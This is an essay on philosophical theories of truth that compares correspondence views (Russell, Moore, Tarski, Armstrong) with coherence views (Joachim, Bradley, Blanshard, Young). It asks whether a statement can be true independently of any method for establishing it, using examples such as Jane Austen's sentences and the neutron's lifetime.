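# Can a statement be true independently of any method for establishing it? Correspondence, coherence and method-relative views of truth

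## Truth as correspondence to facts

The correspondence theory holds that a statement is true when it agrees with the way things are. In the classical version, put forward by the early twentieth-century Cambridge philosophers Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore, a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, and until about 1900 most philosophers thought it too obvious to argue for. According to the Logic Museum, a website on the history of logic, the term "correspondence theory" almost certainly comes from an opponent, H. H. Joachim, in 1906. The theory still has more adherents than any rival. In a 2009 survey of faculty at 99 philosophy departments, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, 50.8% accepted or leaned toward correspondence. Another 24.8% preferred deflationary theories,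 on which truth has no nature to discover, and 6.9% preferred epistemic theories, which define truth through evidence or inquiry.

Moore (1953), in *Some Main Problems of Philosophy*, a book of lectures from 1910–11, imagined a friend who believes that Moore has gone away for his holidays. If Moore has gone, the belief is true, and if the belief is true, Moore has gone. Moore thought that people easily mistake this equivalence for a definition. The statement "I have gone away" says nothing about any belief, and it could be a fact that he had gone even if nobody believed it. Calling the friend's belief true ascribes to it a property that it shares with other true beliefs, such as a shopman's true belief that a parcel has gone out. Moore proposed that this property is standing in a certain relation to some fact. If the friend's belief is true, it has this relation only to the fact that Moore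 has gone away. He named the relation "correspondence", admitted that he could not analyse it, and held that everybody is already acquainted with it, much as one is acquainted with the colour vermilion.

Russell's chapter *Truth and Falsehood* (1912) tries to analyse correspondence through the example of Othello, who believes falsely that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell argued that this belief cannot be a relation between Othello and a single object, Desdemona's love for Cassio, because there is no such object, and if there were, the belief would be true. He therefore made believing a relation that joins four things into a complex, namely Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio, with the last three in a definite order. Loving is only one of the items joined, "a brick in the structure, not the cement". If Desdemona did love Cassio, there would be a second complex, containing just Desdemona,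 loving and Cassio in the same order, and there loving would be the cement. The belief is true if this second complex, the corresponding fact, exists, and false if it does not.

The second complex does not include Othello or anything about how he reached his belief, such as Iago's hints or the handkerchief, so the theory makes truth independent of every method. If someone believes that Charles I died in his bed, the belief is false because of what happened in 1649, however carefully the person reached it. On Russell's account, minds create beliefs but do not make them true, except in special cases such as the belief that one will catch a train, where the believer can bring the fact about.

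Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, made the same point by distinguishing what truth is from a criterion of truth, a test for recognising it. A criterion is like a trade-mark, which shows the buyer that a certain firm made an article but isn't what makes the article that firm's product. Experiments, archives and measurements are at best criteria in this sense, and Russell doubted that any criterion works in every case.

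In this early version, Russell and Moore ascribed truth primarily to beliefs, so a world containing only matter would have facts but no truths. This needs correcting, because someone can believe that a baby will be a boy or a girl without believing either half, and the truth of the whole belief depends on the truth of the halves. There must therefore be truths and falsehoods that nobody believes, so most later correspondence theorists ascribe truth to sentences or to propositions, meaning what a sentence expresses or a person believes.

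### The quarrel with the idealists

Russell and Moore were arguing against the British idealists, above all F. H. Bradley and Joachim. Joachim held that truth is one complete system, so a single judgement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is true only as part of that system and only partly true by itself. No judgement is plainly false either, so Joachim located error in the believer's confidence that a partial truth is the whole truth. Russell replied that, on this view, a man who is sure that Bishop Stubbs, the Victorian historian, wore episcopal gaiters would be in error, while a philosopher who affirms, only as a partial truth, that Stubbs was hanged for murder would not. A jury needs a sense in which "A murdered B" is simply true or simply false, and Joachim's view doesn't provide one.

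Russell traced the idealist view to what he called the axiom of internal relations, the doctrine that every relation is grounded in the natures of the things it relates. If the axiom is true, a full account of any one thing includes its relations to everything else, and nobody can state a fact about it in isolation. Russell argued against the axiom using the relation "greater than". If one volume is greater than another, this relation cannot be reduced to the size of each, because the first size must itself be greater than the second. Any attempted reduction must therefore end in a relation that does not reduce to qualities of the things related. The world can then consist of many things and separate facts, and a single fact can be enough to make a belief true.

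Moore attacked Bradley's claim that every belief is partly true and partly false. Some beliefs are like that because they combine several beliefs. Someone who recalls the colour of a dress in a picture may be right that it was crimson but wrong about the exact shade. One component of the belief is then simply true and another simply false. But if every belief were partly false, each component would be partly false too, and none would be simply true. Moore concluded that Bradley's doctrine makes all beliefs wholly false in the ordinary sense.

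These are good arguments against the view that only the whole truth is completely true. They do not show that truth is correspondence, since a philosopher could accept many separate truths and still define truth by something other than facts.

### From whole statements to their parts

In its simplest form, the correspondence theory pairs each true statement with a fact. Many of its defenders have added that the two share a structure, with the parts of the statement standing for the parts of the fact. This works well for "the cat is on the mat" but badly for "Socrates is mortal or Socrates is living still", which would seem to require a fact with an "or" in it.

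Russell and his former pupil Ludwig Wittgenstein dealt with this problem through logical atomism. Only the simplest statements, the atomic ones, correspond to facts. Words such as "or" and "and" stand for nothing in the world; they build larger statements whose truth depends entirely on the truth of the smaller ones. Russell, in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, lectures he gave in 1918, explained "or" by a truth table and held that the table exhausts its meaning:

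| p | q | p or q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | false |

If p is true because it corresponds to a fact, then "p or q" is also true, and no further fact is necessary. Only atomic statements need to correspond to facts, and logic determines the truth of the statements built from them. But this doesn't work for every compound statement. "I believe that p" contains p, but its truth does not depend on whether p is true, since people believe some truths and some falsehoods. Statements about what would have happened if things had gone otherwise are also hard to handle with truth tables. It has also never been clear which statements are atomic. Russell and Wittgenstein seem to have thought that reflection could settle the matter. David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who revived atomism late in the twentieth century, left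 it to science to find out what the basic properties and relations are.

A third version takes even the atomic statements apart. It draws on the definition of truth that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s, and it replaces correspondence by two relations between words and things: names denote objects, and predicates apply to objects. (Tarski's own term for the second, in its general form, is "satisfaction": an object satisfies "x is white" if it is white.) A toy language shows how it works. Let it have two names, "Terra" and "Luna", one predicate, "planeta", and the words "not" and "or". Six clauses suffice:

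1. "Terra" denotes the Earth.
2. "Luna" denotes the Moon.
3. "Planeta" applies to an object if and only if that object is a planet.
4. A name followed by a predicate is a true sentence if and only if the predicate applies to the object that the name denotes.
5. "Not S" is true if and only if S is not true.
6. "S or T" is true if and only if S is true or T is true, or both.

We can also apply the clauses to the sentence "not (Luna planeta or not Terra planeta)". "Luna" denotes the Moon, which is not a planet, so by clauses 2, 3 and 4 "Luna planeta" is not true. "Terra" denotes the Earth, which is a planet, so by clauses 1, 3 and 4 "Terra planeta" is true, and by clause 5 "not Terra planeta" is not true. Neither side of the "or" is true, so by clause 6 the part in brackets is not true, and by clause 5 the whole sentence is true.

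The calculation involves only words, two heavenly bodies, and whether each body is a planet. It doesn't involve evidence, or facts as a special kind of entity. Tarski's full method also covers "all" by treating a variable as a temporary name, so "for all x, x is F" is true when "x is F" is true whatever object "x" names.

The American philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) that such a definition explains less than its admirers supposed. On his reading, Tarski reduced truth to denotation but left denotation unexplained. Tarski had promised to use no semantic notion, such as denotation, unless he could first reduce it to other notions, and he kept the promise with what amounts to a list, like clauses 1 to 3 above. *Meaning and the Moral Sciences*, a book by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, has a similar list for a language with just two predicates, "is the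 moon" and "is blue". Such a list gives the right results but doesn't explain what about speakers and the Earth makes "Terra" a name of the Earth. Field compared it to a definition of chemical valence that lists a number for each element without explaining what in the atoms accounts for the number.

Field wanted the missing account, and he and others have hoped for a causal one, on which a name denotes whatever stands in the right causal relation to its use. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, thought no such account was necessary. He regarded denotation and satisfaction as theoretical notions, justified because they help explain the truth of whole sentences. Deflationists go further and take Tarski's work to show that truth has no nature to explain. Field's demand has some force for scientific language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from his later work,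 Newton's word "mass", which picked out neither of the two quantities that relativity theory distinguishes, rest mass and relativistic mass. Yet if Newton said that the Earth has more mass than the Moon, he surely said something true. So a sentence can apparently be true although one of its words has no single definite reference, which the clauses as they stand do not allow for.

### Truthmakers

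Since the 1980s, a number of philosophers have defended truthmaker theory, which holds that for every truth there is something in the world that makes it true. Armstrong, its best-known defender, presented it as a liberal form of the correspondence theory. The two theories are close and differ partly in name, but there are also real differences between them.

A correspondence theory normally defines truth, but the truthmaker principle cannot do so because "makes true" already contains the word "true". Philosophers use the principle to guide ontology, the study of what there is, by asking what the world must contain if the statements they accept are true. The truthmaker may be a fact for one statement and a single object or an event for another. Statements and truthmakers also do not match one to one. The existence of any one human being is enough to make "there are human beings" true, so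 this statement has billions of truthmakers, and each of those people is a truthmaker for many other statements. Truthmaking also runs only from world to statement, while correspondence seems to hold equally in both directions.

The principle expresses a realist attitude, but a person can use the phrase "what makes it true" without being a realist. Someone who defines truth as coherence can say that coherence with other beliefs is what makes a belief true. They are then using the phrase to define truth, not to refer to anything in the world outside the beliefs. Armstrong used it to refer to a thing or a fact in the world.

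### Are there such things as facts?

Most objections to the theory concern facts, and negative facts have caused the most trouble. If "There is not a hippopotamus in this room" is true, it is unclear what in the world corresponds to it. Russell was inclined to accept negative facts, and recalled that his class at Harvard nearly rioted when he said so. One of the students, Raphael Demos, then published an alternative. On his proposal, "this chalk is not red" means that some true proposition, for instance that the chalk is white, is incompatible with its being red. Russell answered that the incompatibility would then have to be an objective fact, and that this is hardly simpler than a negative fact.

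General statements raise a related difficulty. Russell pointed out in the first of the same lectures that a record of every particular fact in the universe would still be incomplete until one added that these are all the particular facts there are. So he accepted general facts as well. Armstrong used this addition to solve both problems. He posited a "totality fact", a second-order fact that the positive first-order facts are all the first-order facts. If the positive facts about the room include no hippopotamus, and those are all the facts about the room, then there is no hippopotamus in it.

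That is economical, though "and there are no more" still sounds negative, and a critic may feel that Armstrong has merely combined all the negative facts into one. Many commentators have thought Russell's position indefensible, but Patterson's *The Logical Structure of Russell's Negative Facts* defends it as consistent with the rest of logical atomism. Russell himself gave it up. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), he repeated a definition from an earlier book, on which a belief that denies something is true if there is no such fact as the one it denies. Clause 5 of the toy language amounts to the same thing, and this approach seems the better course. It means abandoning the principle that every truth has a truthmaker, but it does not make truth depend on anybody's methods, since the room can lack a hippopotamus whether or not anyone has looked.

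J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who held a kind of correspondence theory himself, objected more generally that the traditional theory reads features of language into the world by giving facts subjects and predicates, as if they were sentences. In his own version, from 1950, conventions link a whole statement to a situation, without matching their parts. But language has no separate convention for each statement. People understand new sentences because they know the words and how they combine.

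Defenders of facts have replied that language may have its structure partly because the world has that structure. On its own, this reply only sets one presumption against another. A stronger argument is that John's loving Mary and Mary's loving John are different situations, although they involve the same two people and the same relation. A list of people and relations would leave out that difference. Many facts can also be observed, and seeing that the cat is on the mat is different from seeing the cat, the mat or both. Anyone still unconvinced can adopt the version of correspondence based on reference and satisfaction, which uses the order of the names to distinguish the two cases of loving and does not mention facts.

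The most technical objection is the slingshot, so called because a small weapon is supposed to bring down a giant. Davidson used it in 1969 to argue that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one, which commentators call the Big Fact. It needs two assumptions. The first is that within the phrase "the fact that ..." one may replace a sentence by any logically equivalent sentence. The second is that within the same phrase one may replace a term for a thing by another term for the same thing. Let s be the sentence "snow is white":

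1. s corresponds to the fact that snow is white.
2. s corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and snow is white) is identical with (the x such that x is Diogenes).
3. s corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and grass is green) is identical with (the x such that x is Diogenes).
4. s corresponds to the fact that grass is green.

The phrase that begins the identity in line 2 picks out Diogenes if snow is white and nothing if it is not, so the identity holds exactly when snow is white, and the first assumption permits the step from line 1. Since snow is white and grass is green, the phrases that begin the identities in lines 2 and 3 both pick out Diogenes, and the second assumption permits replacing one with the other. Line 4 follows from line 3 by the first assumption. "Grass is green" could have been any truth, so every true sentence corresponds to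 every fact, and to say that a sentence corresponds to the facts is to say nothing in particular.

Critics reject both assumptions. They object to the second on the grounds that the bracketed phrases are descriptions, not names, and that descriptions behave differently under substitution. They object to the first on the grounds that two sentences may be logically equivalent and still express different facts. The objection to the first assumption is simpler and, for a correspondence theorist, more natural. The fact that snow is white concerns snow, while the identity in line 2 also concerns a Greek philosopher, so someone who thinks that facts have constituents has no reason to grant that the two are one fact. The argument does show that a believer in facts must explain when facts are the same and when they are different. It does not affect the version of the correspondence theory that does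 without facts, and Davidson himself regarded satisfaction as what remains of the idea of correspondence.

### Correspondence without realism

Russell introduced his 1918 lectures with what he called a truism: there are facts, and our opinions about them do not alter them. This claim is separate from the definition of truth, because one can accept that true beliefs correspond to facts and still deny that the facts are independent of minds. J. M. E. McTaggart, a Cambridge idealist of the generation before Russell, held this combination of views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as a correspondence theorist, although in his metaphysics reality consists of minds and their contents. A philosopher could likewise say that the facts depend on what people are able to believe or find out. Truth would still be correspondence to facts, but neither the facts nor truth would be independent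 of methods.

The converse holds too. Many who reject the correspondence theory, deflationists among them, are realists about the physical world.

The correspondence theory also does not settle by itself whether every statement is either true or false. If a statement counts as false whenever no fact corresponds to it, then every statement is one or the other. But some correspondence theorists instead define falsehood as correspondence to a state of affairs that does not obtain, such as snow's being green. This allows for statements that correspond neither to a fact nor to such a state of affairs, and so have no truth value. The definition of truth as correspondence therefore cannot by itself establish realism about truth, the view that truth depends on how things are and that a statement may be true even if no possible evidence could show it. Russell and Moore supported realism by also holding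 that facts, with few exceptions, do not depend on anyone's thinking.

### Jane Austen and the neutron

With that addition, the theory implies that "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807" is true if she wrote ten that day and false if she wrote nine, eleven or none. Its truth does not depend on whether a manuscript survives, anyone counted, or anyone has ever believed the sentence. If "ten" means exactly ten, the dispute over negative facts returns, because the sentence also requires that there was no eleventh. A follower of Armstrong will appeal to a totality fact, while a follower of the later Russell will say that there was no eleventh sentence and that nothing further need exist.

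"A free neutron lives on average less than 880 seconds" is true if the average lifetime of free neutrons is below that figure. On the correspondence view, calling this finding objectively correct is a claim about neutrons, not about whether the experiment was sound or the experimenters agree. Both may be excellent reasons for believing the finding, but a faultless measurement could still give a false result.

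The neutron sentence is harder for the theory to account for than the Austen sentence. It is general and statistical, so a theorist who appeals to facts has to say whether the corresponding fact is a pattern across all free neutrons or a tendency that each of them has. It also contains a word for something nobody can see. The sentence can only be about neutrons if "neutron" denotes them, and Field accused Tarski of failing to explain what connects a word to the things it denotes.

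## Truth as coherence within a system of beliefs

In a coherence theory of truth, a statement is true when it fits together in the right way with a body of other statements or beliefs. The theory therefore doesn't need to connect the word "neutron" with neutrons. It grew out of British idealism, though the idealists held a more ambitious view than the version philosophers discuss today.

### One system, and truth by degrees

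Joachim (1906), in *The Nature of Truth*, approached coherence by criticizing correspondence. He argued that simple elements, taken singly, match nothing, so a portrait cannot correspond to a face merely because their elements match one by one. A patch of paint corresponds to the sitter's nose only because it plays the same role in the portrait as the nose does in the face. Any correspondence between parts therefore depends on how each whole is structured.

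He therefore looked for truth in what he called a "significant whole", whose elements all involve and determine one another. A centaur is easy to picture, but any account of how its internal organs would work soon conflicts with anatomy and physiology. People once found it hard to picture inhabitants on the far side of the Earth, yet astronomy requires that there be a far side. Coherence in this sense requires much more than freedom from contradiction, which a careful liar can also achieve.

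Joachim held that only an ideal experience that takes in everything is a completely coherent whole. Human knowledge is still growing and never reaches this ideal, so on his view no human judgement is wholly true. He tested this on the judgement that 3² = 9. For a boy learning his tables, it is one more item to memorise, like the Latin word for "table", while for an arithmetician it may sum up the whole science of number. The judgement has a definite meaning only within the number system, and Joachim inferred that its degree of truth depends on how much of that system the thinker brings to it.

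He treated "Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC" the same way. The actual event was the act of an ambitious general who led an army and knew what the crossing would do to politics in Rome. It did not contain, as a separate fact, a man merely crossing a stream. The short sentence is therefore true only to a degree, and it survives in a full history of the Republic as a first rough hypothesis survives in an established theory.

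Joachim considered the obvious objection that a partial truth is the whole truth about part of the matter. He replied that the meaning of a judgement changes with its context. But if the schoolboy and the arithmetician mean different things by the same words, each may be saying something simply true. And leaving out Caesar's motives does not make what a sentence states any less true.

Joachim admitted at the end of the book that the coherence view suffers "shipwreck at the very entrance of the harbour". The view should explain how a single perfect whole comes to contain separate minds that make mistakes, and he could not explain this. He also held that human knowledge is always about something other than itself, as the correspondence view says. A theory of truth is a piece of human knowledge too, so if truth is coherence, the coherence theory cannot be completely true. Joachim still thought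 it was nearer the truth than its rivals.

In *On Truth and Copying*, a chapter of his *Essays on Truth and Reality* (1914), Bradley argued that perfect truth would simply be the universe. If the truth about reality differed from reality itself, reality would have some feature that the truth lacked. Any such feature we knew of would belong to our knowledge and so to truth, and one we did not know of would be nothing to us. Ordinary truth falls short of perfect truth because it has to accept many facts without explanation and can never take in the whole past and future. Bradley allowed that we may speak of truth as corresponding to facts "from a lower point of view", since an inquirer must suppress private wishes and follow the object.

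The second half of the dilemma is weak. Something can be nothing to us and still exist, and a defender of correspondence will insist that reality may well contain things nobody knows. A truth can also differ from reality without being defective, just as a map can differ from the country it shows and still be accurate.

### Did Russell invent the theory?

Candlish and Damnjanovic argue in *The Coherence Theory of Truth* that the idealists held an identity theory, on which a judgement would be fully true only if it were the reality it is about. They start from the point that if perfect truth is the universe itself, truth is hardly a relation among propositions. On their reading of Bradley, at most one judgement could be true, the one that captures all of reality, and even that one would fail because describing reality divides what is really undivided. On this reading, the idealists called truth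 coherent only because they thought reality was coherent.

On this account, the modern coherence theory began with Russell's 1907 paper on Joachim's book. Russell objected that a coherent set of false propositions could include "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". He assumed that his opponents thought a proposition is true if it belongs to some coherent set. Later readers took this to be the idealists' view.

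There is a strong case that Bradley did not hold a coherence theory of truth, since he called the identity of truth, knowledge and reality "necessary and fundamental". Stern (2004), in *Coherence as a Test for Truth*, reports that specialists now generally deny that he held one, although they disagree about what he held instead. Candlish and Damnjanovic write that Joachim did not use the label, but he refers to "the coherence-theory" more than once in his book. They are right, however, that he did not treat truth as coherence among beliefs, since the whole he had in mind was an experience and he wanted "a system, not of truths, but of truth".

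Brand Blanshard, the idealists' American follower, is harder to classify. According to the thesis *Blanshard on Truth and Necessity*, he held that coherence is both the criterion and the nature of truth. Candlish and Damnjanovic regard such phrases as a slip, and doubt that any good twentieth-century analytic philosopher held the coherence theory Russell attacked. James Young, who defended a version of it in 1995, seems to be a counterexample.

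### The modern theory and its two blanks

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, the general form of the modern theory holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with a particular set of propositions, the "specified set". Correspondence theories use a different relation, correspondence, and relate a true proposition to features of the world instead of to other propositions. The general form of the coherence theory leaves open what "coheres" means and which propositions belong to the specified set.

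Some early versions of the coherence theory defined coherence as consistency, which cannot work. "Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807" is consistent with everything that anybody believes about her, and so is the same sentence with "eleven" in place of "ten". On this definition, both would be true, although they contradict each other.

A better candidate is entailment, either strict logical entailment or some looser kind of support, so that a proposition is true if members of the specified set entail it. But every proposition entails itself, so everything in the set counts as true, and what the theory counts as true depends almost entirely on which set is chosen. A third candidate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bradley, is mutual explanatory support. The neutron sentence would be true because it and physicists' other beliefs about radioactive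 decay help to explain one another. An advantage of this version is that a belief in the set can still be false if it neither explains the other beliefs nor is explained by them.

Coherence theorists usually hold that a true proposition must cohere with propositions that somebody believes, but they differ over whose beliefs count and when. Young chose the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people currently believe. Hilary Putnam chose the beliefs that people like us would hold at the limit of inquiry. Some idealists apparently meant the beliefs of an omniscient being.

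If the set is either of the two made up of human beliefs, the coherence theory conflicts with realism about truth. It gives up bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, because for many propositions, such as those about how many sentences Austen wrote, neither the proposition nor any contrary coheres with the set. It also gives up evidence-transcendent truth, meaning truth that nobody could ever establish, since people can in principle find out whether a proposition coheres with their beliefs. A theorist who instead chooses the beliefs of an omniscient being can keep bivalence, because those beliefs settle every question.

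### From the test of truth to its nature

Much of the appeal of the theory that truth consists in coherence comes from a second, more plausible claim, that coherence is how we tell what is true. Stern argues that Bradley and Blanshard were both mainly concerned with this second claim when they discussed knowledge. The second claim also differs from the claim that coherence is what justifies a belief.

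Bradley made his case in a 1909 article, reprinted in the *Essays*. His opponents held that perception and memory supply some judgements that cannot be mistaken. Bradley granted that a bare feeling cannot be mistaken, but argued that it does not identify any particular fact. To do that, one must judge something like "I am here and now having such a sensation". The "I" brings in a person with a past, and the "here" and "now" bring in an order of places and times. Each of these introduces a possibility of error.

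Perceptions and memories conflict, so nobody can accept them all. Bradley held that we keep those which give us the widest and most orderly view of the world and class the rest as errors. We are practically certain that Louis XVI went to the guillotine, because treating this as a mistake would disrupt so many of our other beliefs. On this view, our starting judgements are like foundations only at first, and we may later have to give up any one of them.

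Blanshard extended the argument in *The Nature of Thought* (1939). Nobody can check a statement about the past by looking. Even when scientists can look, they do not treat a single observation as conclusive if it conflicts with what they otherwise know. Self-evidence also involves coherence. Someone asked why 2 + 2 must be 4 may first reply that it is obvious. Blanshard thought that the same person, if pressed, would point out that all of arithmetic would collapse if the sum were 5. Stern quotes him as calling this an appeal to the coherence of the proposition "with an enormous mass of others".

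From here Blanshard argued that coherence must also be the nature of truth:

1. Coherence with a set of beliefs is the test of truth.
2. If truth were correspondence to facts, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match the facts.
3. So if truth were correspondence, coherence would not be the test of truth.
4. Therefore truth is not correspondence.

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher sympathetic to coherence as a test, replied in 1973 that the third line does not follow. The possibility of a mismatch shows only that the test can fail, and a correspondence theorist expects a good but fallible test to give the wrong result sometimes. Russell's distinction between a product and its trade-mark supports the same reply.

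Rescher's reply succeeds, and Bradley's own account supports it. Bradley held that no judgement of perception is more than probable, because only an "all-embracing ordered whole" would give certainty and we cannot reach one. Blanshard could answer that coherence with such a whole would be an infallible test of truth. But nobody has applied that test, and Blanshard's examples from history, science and arithmetic concern the test people actually use.

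Young's argument is better because it does not rely on the test being infallible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the truth conditions of a sentence are the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it. Speakers can make a practice of asserting a sentence only under conditions that they can recognise as justifying it. The only such conditions are those in which the sentence coheres with their other beliefs, so these are its truth conditions.

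The last premise depends on the idea that nobody can step outside their beliefs to compare them with facts, which Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel had already used to defend coherence. The first premise is at least as open to question. Someone who knows what a sentence is and how to count knows what it would be for Austen to have written ten sentences, and this doesn't seem to require any practice of asserting that she did. Young would have to show that learning the individual words already limits people to conditions they can recognise.

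### The bishop who was not hanged

Russell's objection about Bishop Stubbs is still the best-known objection to the coherence theory. Stubbs was not hanged, but a skilful novelist could presumably invent a trial, a motive and a cover-up to make a story in which he was hanged as coherent as the historical record. If coherence made propositions true, it would then be true that Stubbs was hanged.

Bradley replied that Russell had applied the test of coherence too narrowly. A single story may be as free of discrepancy as the truth, but accepting mere fancies on the same footing as testimony would throw one's whole view of the world into chaos. He also considered the suggestion that someone might invent an entire world, larger and tidier than the one we perceive. He answered that a comprehensive system must also include the opposite inventions, which cancel the first, whereas perceptions do not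 cancel in this way because nobody can produce them at will. He added that if this answer failed, he would define truth as what best orders the data of immediate experience and perception, though he did not think he would have to.

This is a convincing defence of coherence as a test of truth. Someone who defines truth as coherence cannot use all of it, though, because it gives perception a special position on the ground that we do not choose our perceptions. Modern coherence theorists reply more simply that a proposition is made true by coherence with a specified set of things that people believe, rather than with any set whatever, and nobody believes the set in which Stubbs was hanged.

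That deals with the example, but it does not yet pick out a single set. If two people disagree on just one question, their beliefs yield two equally large consistent sets, one for each answer. Size does not distinguish these sets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simplicity and fit with observation may not either. A coherence theorist can say that only what coheres with all the tied sets is true. Then every proposition on which believers divide evenly in this way lacks a truth value, including many that scientists are trying to settle, for as long as the dispute lasts.

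Ralph Walker raised a deeper objection in 1989. The reply to Russell relies on the proposition that people believe the specified set, S, and Walker asked what makes that proposition true. Coherence with S cannot be enough to distinguish S from its rivals, because the set in which Stubbs was hanged can also include, coherently, the proposition that people believe that set. If the coherence theorist appeals instead to people's believing that they believe S, the same question arises again, without end. The remaining answer is that people simply do believe S, but then the proposition that they do seems to be made true by a fact.

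Young defended the coherence theory against Walker in 2001. The reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that a coherence theorist may accept that there is a set which people believe. This is an objective fact. It does not follow that the fact is the truth condition of the proposition that people believe S, which is true, like any other proposition, because it coheres with S. (A second regress is harmless. If p is true because it coheres with S, then "p coheres with S" must also be true because it coheres with S, and so on, but the correspondence theory generates a parallel series.)

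The reply avoids contradiction but creates a serious problem for the coherence theory. It accepts that a fact about what people believe can obtain independently of coherence, and it uses this fact to decide which propositions are true. If there can be such facts about what people believe, there can presumably be such facts about bishops. The coherence theorist then has to explain why bishops' deaths have nothing to do with the truth of sentences about those deaths, and that explanation depends entirely on an argument like Young's about assertion.

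### Does coherence presuppose logic?

Russell added another objection in 1912. Two propositions cohere only if they can both be true, so coherence presupposes the law of non-contradiction, that a proposition and its negation are never both true. If the law were false, nothing would cohere or fail to cohere with anything. The law's truth therefore cannot consist in coherence.

Coherence theorists can reply that the law coheres with our belief that people can reason and communicate. Reasoning and communication would be impossible unless some system of beliefs contained that law or one much like it. Coherence theorists need not consider what would happen if the law were false, because they do not suppose that it is false.

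I think that is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but part of Russell's point still holds. Two beliefs can conflict even if nobody believes a law forbidding conflict. So a coherence theorist needs facts about which beliefs fit together, as well as facts about which beliefs people hold.

### Snow, and a world older than minds

Colin McGinn argued in 2002 that coherence theorists are committed to idealism. His argument combines their definition with the equivalence schema, the pattern "the proposition that p is true if and only if p":

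1. It is true that snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs.
2. It is true that snow falls from the sky if and only if snow falls from the sky.
3. So snow falls from the sky if and only if the belief that it does coheres with other beliefs.

It seems to follow that no snow could fall in a world without believers, which McGinn took to be absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that he reads the second line as "true because snow falls". Coherence theorists deny that falling snow makes the statement true, since they hold that only coherence makes anything true.

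This reply is not enough. The third line follows from the first two regardless of which facts explain which, and if the first two hold in every possible situation, snow does depend on belief. A coherence theorist can give a better reply by fixing the specified set as the one people actually hold and using it to judge imaginary situations too. Our actual beliefs include the belief that snow would fall even if nobody existed, so on the theory it is true that it would. It is still odd that the claim that snow is independent of our beliefs is true only because we believe it, or believe things that support it.

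Paul Thagard objected to the coherence theory in 2007. He argued that, since the evidence suggests the world existed before there were any minds to represent it, the aim of a representation should be to describe that world, not merely to relate to other representations. He concluded that the theory "implausibly gives minds too large a place in constituting truth", though he did not claim to refute it.

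A coherence theorist can reply by denying that propositions represent a mind-independent world. To assert a proposition would then be to assert that a system of beliefs supports it. But this reply avoids Thagard's argument only by changing what most assertions are about. A geologist who says that the Earth is older than any living thing, for example, does not seem to be talking about a system of beliefs.

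Candlish and Damnjanovic trace this trouble to the widely shared thought that if something is true, it is true because of the way the world is. Coherence theorists who reject this thought appear to refute themselves. If they accept it and still hold that only beliefs make beliefs true, then the favoured set of beliefs must be the world. This again makes truth identical with reality, and it is close to idealism. The dilemma is serious for anyone who holds that all truth consists in coherence but that the physical world does not depend on beliefs.

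### Coherence for some truths only

A more modest theorist can apply the coherence theory only where there seem to be no facts to do the work. Counterfactual conditionals, mathematics and morals are the usual candidates. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this list to Crispin Wright, but its bibliography suggests that it means a 2021 chapter by Walker.)

Jane Austen died at forty-one, so no event corresponds to the statement that she would have finished another novel if she had lived to seventy. Someone who still thinks the statement is true may say that it is true because it coheres with what we believe about her habits and plans. A defender of correspondence can answer that her habits and plans were facts, and that these facts make the statement true, if anything does.

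In mathematics, the closest view to the coherence theory is intuitionism, which holds that a statement is true only if a mental construction proves it. This can be described as coherence with mathematicians' thinking, although proof is a much stricter requirement than fitting in with other beliefs. Few philosophers have tried to develop a coherence theory of mathematics.

W. V. Quine, the American logician and philosopher, wrote in 1981 that scientists can test their claims against "the independent course of observable nature", while moral claims can be tested only against our moral standards. He concluded that "a coherence theory is evidently the lot of ethics". Dale Dorsey took up the suggestion in 2006 and argued that a coherence account of moral truth is workable. Many philosophers also see coherence in John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general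 principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. But Rawls was describing how moral judgements are justified and did not say that their truth consists in this agreement.

In his remark Quine, like Blanshard, infers what makes claims true from how we test them. This inference is easier to defend in ethics for someone who already doubts that there are moral facts beyond our standards, but it gives no reason for that doubt. The problem of the specified set is also worse in ethics than in the Bishop Stubbs example. Nobody believes the story that Stubbs was hanged, but many people live by moral systems that conflict with one another, and each system may be coherent. Unless the theorist can say whose beliefs count, the same act will be right by one set of beliefs and wrong by another.

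The restricted theory avoids McGinn's and Thagard's objections because it leaves statements about snow and the age of the Earth to the correspondence theory. For the same reason, it does not apply to the neutron sentence or to most of what scientists report.

### What a correct finding would be

To call a scientific finding objectively correct, a coherence theorist can start from a distinction that Joachim drew. The angles of a triangle add up to two right angles whether or not you or I think so, and however we came to think it. Joachim argued that this does not imply that the truth is independent of all thinking, or of every process of reaching it. In this sense, a finding is objective if its truth does not depend on any particular person or any particular way of reaching it.

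The coherence theory can account for much of scientific practice. On this view, a laboratory's announced figure for the neutron's lifetime can be wrong because it does not fit with other measurements and accepted theory. Bradley wrote that we trust an observation because of who made it and under what conditions, and because it agrees with our view of the world or at least does not upset it. If it upsets too much, we provisionally reject it, and we accept it only when further confirmation means that rejecting it would disrupt our beliefs more than revising them. The theory also avoids questions that are difficult for the correspondence theory, such as which fact a statistical statement corresponds to and how the word "neutron" gets its reference.

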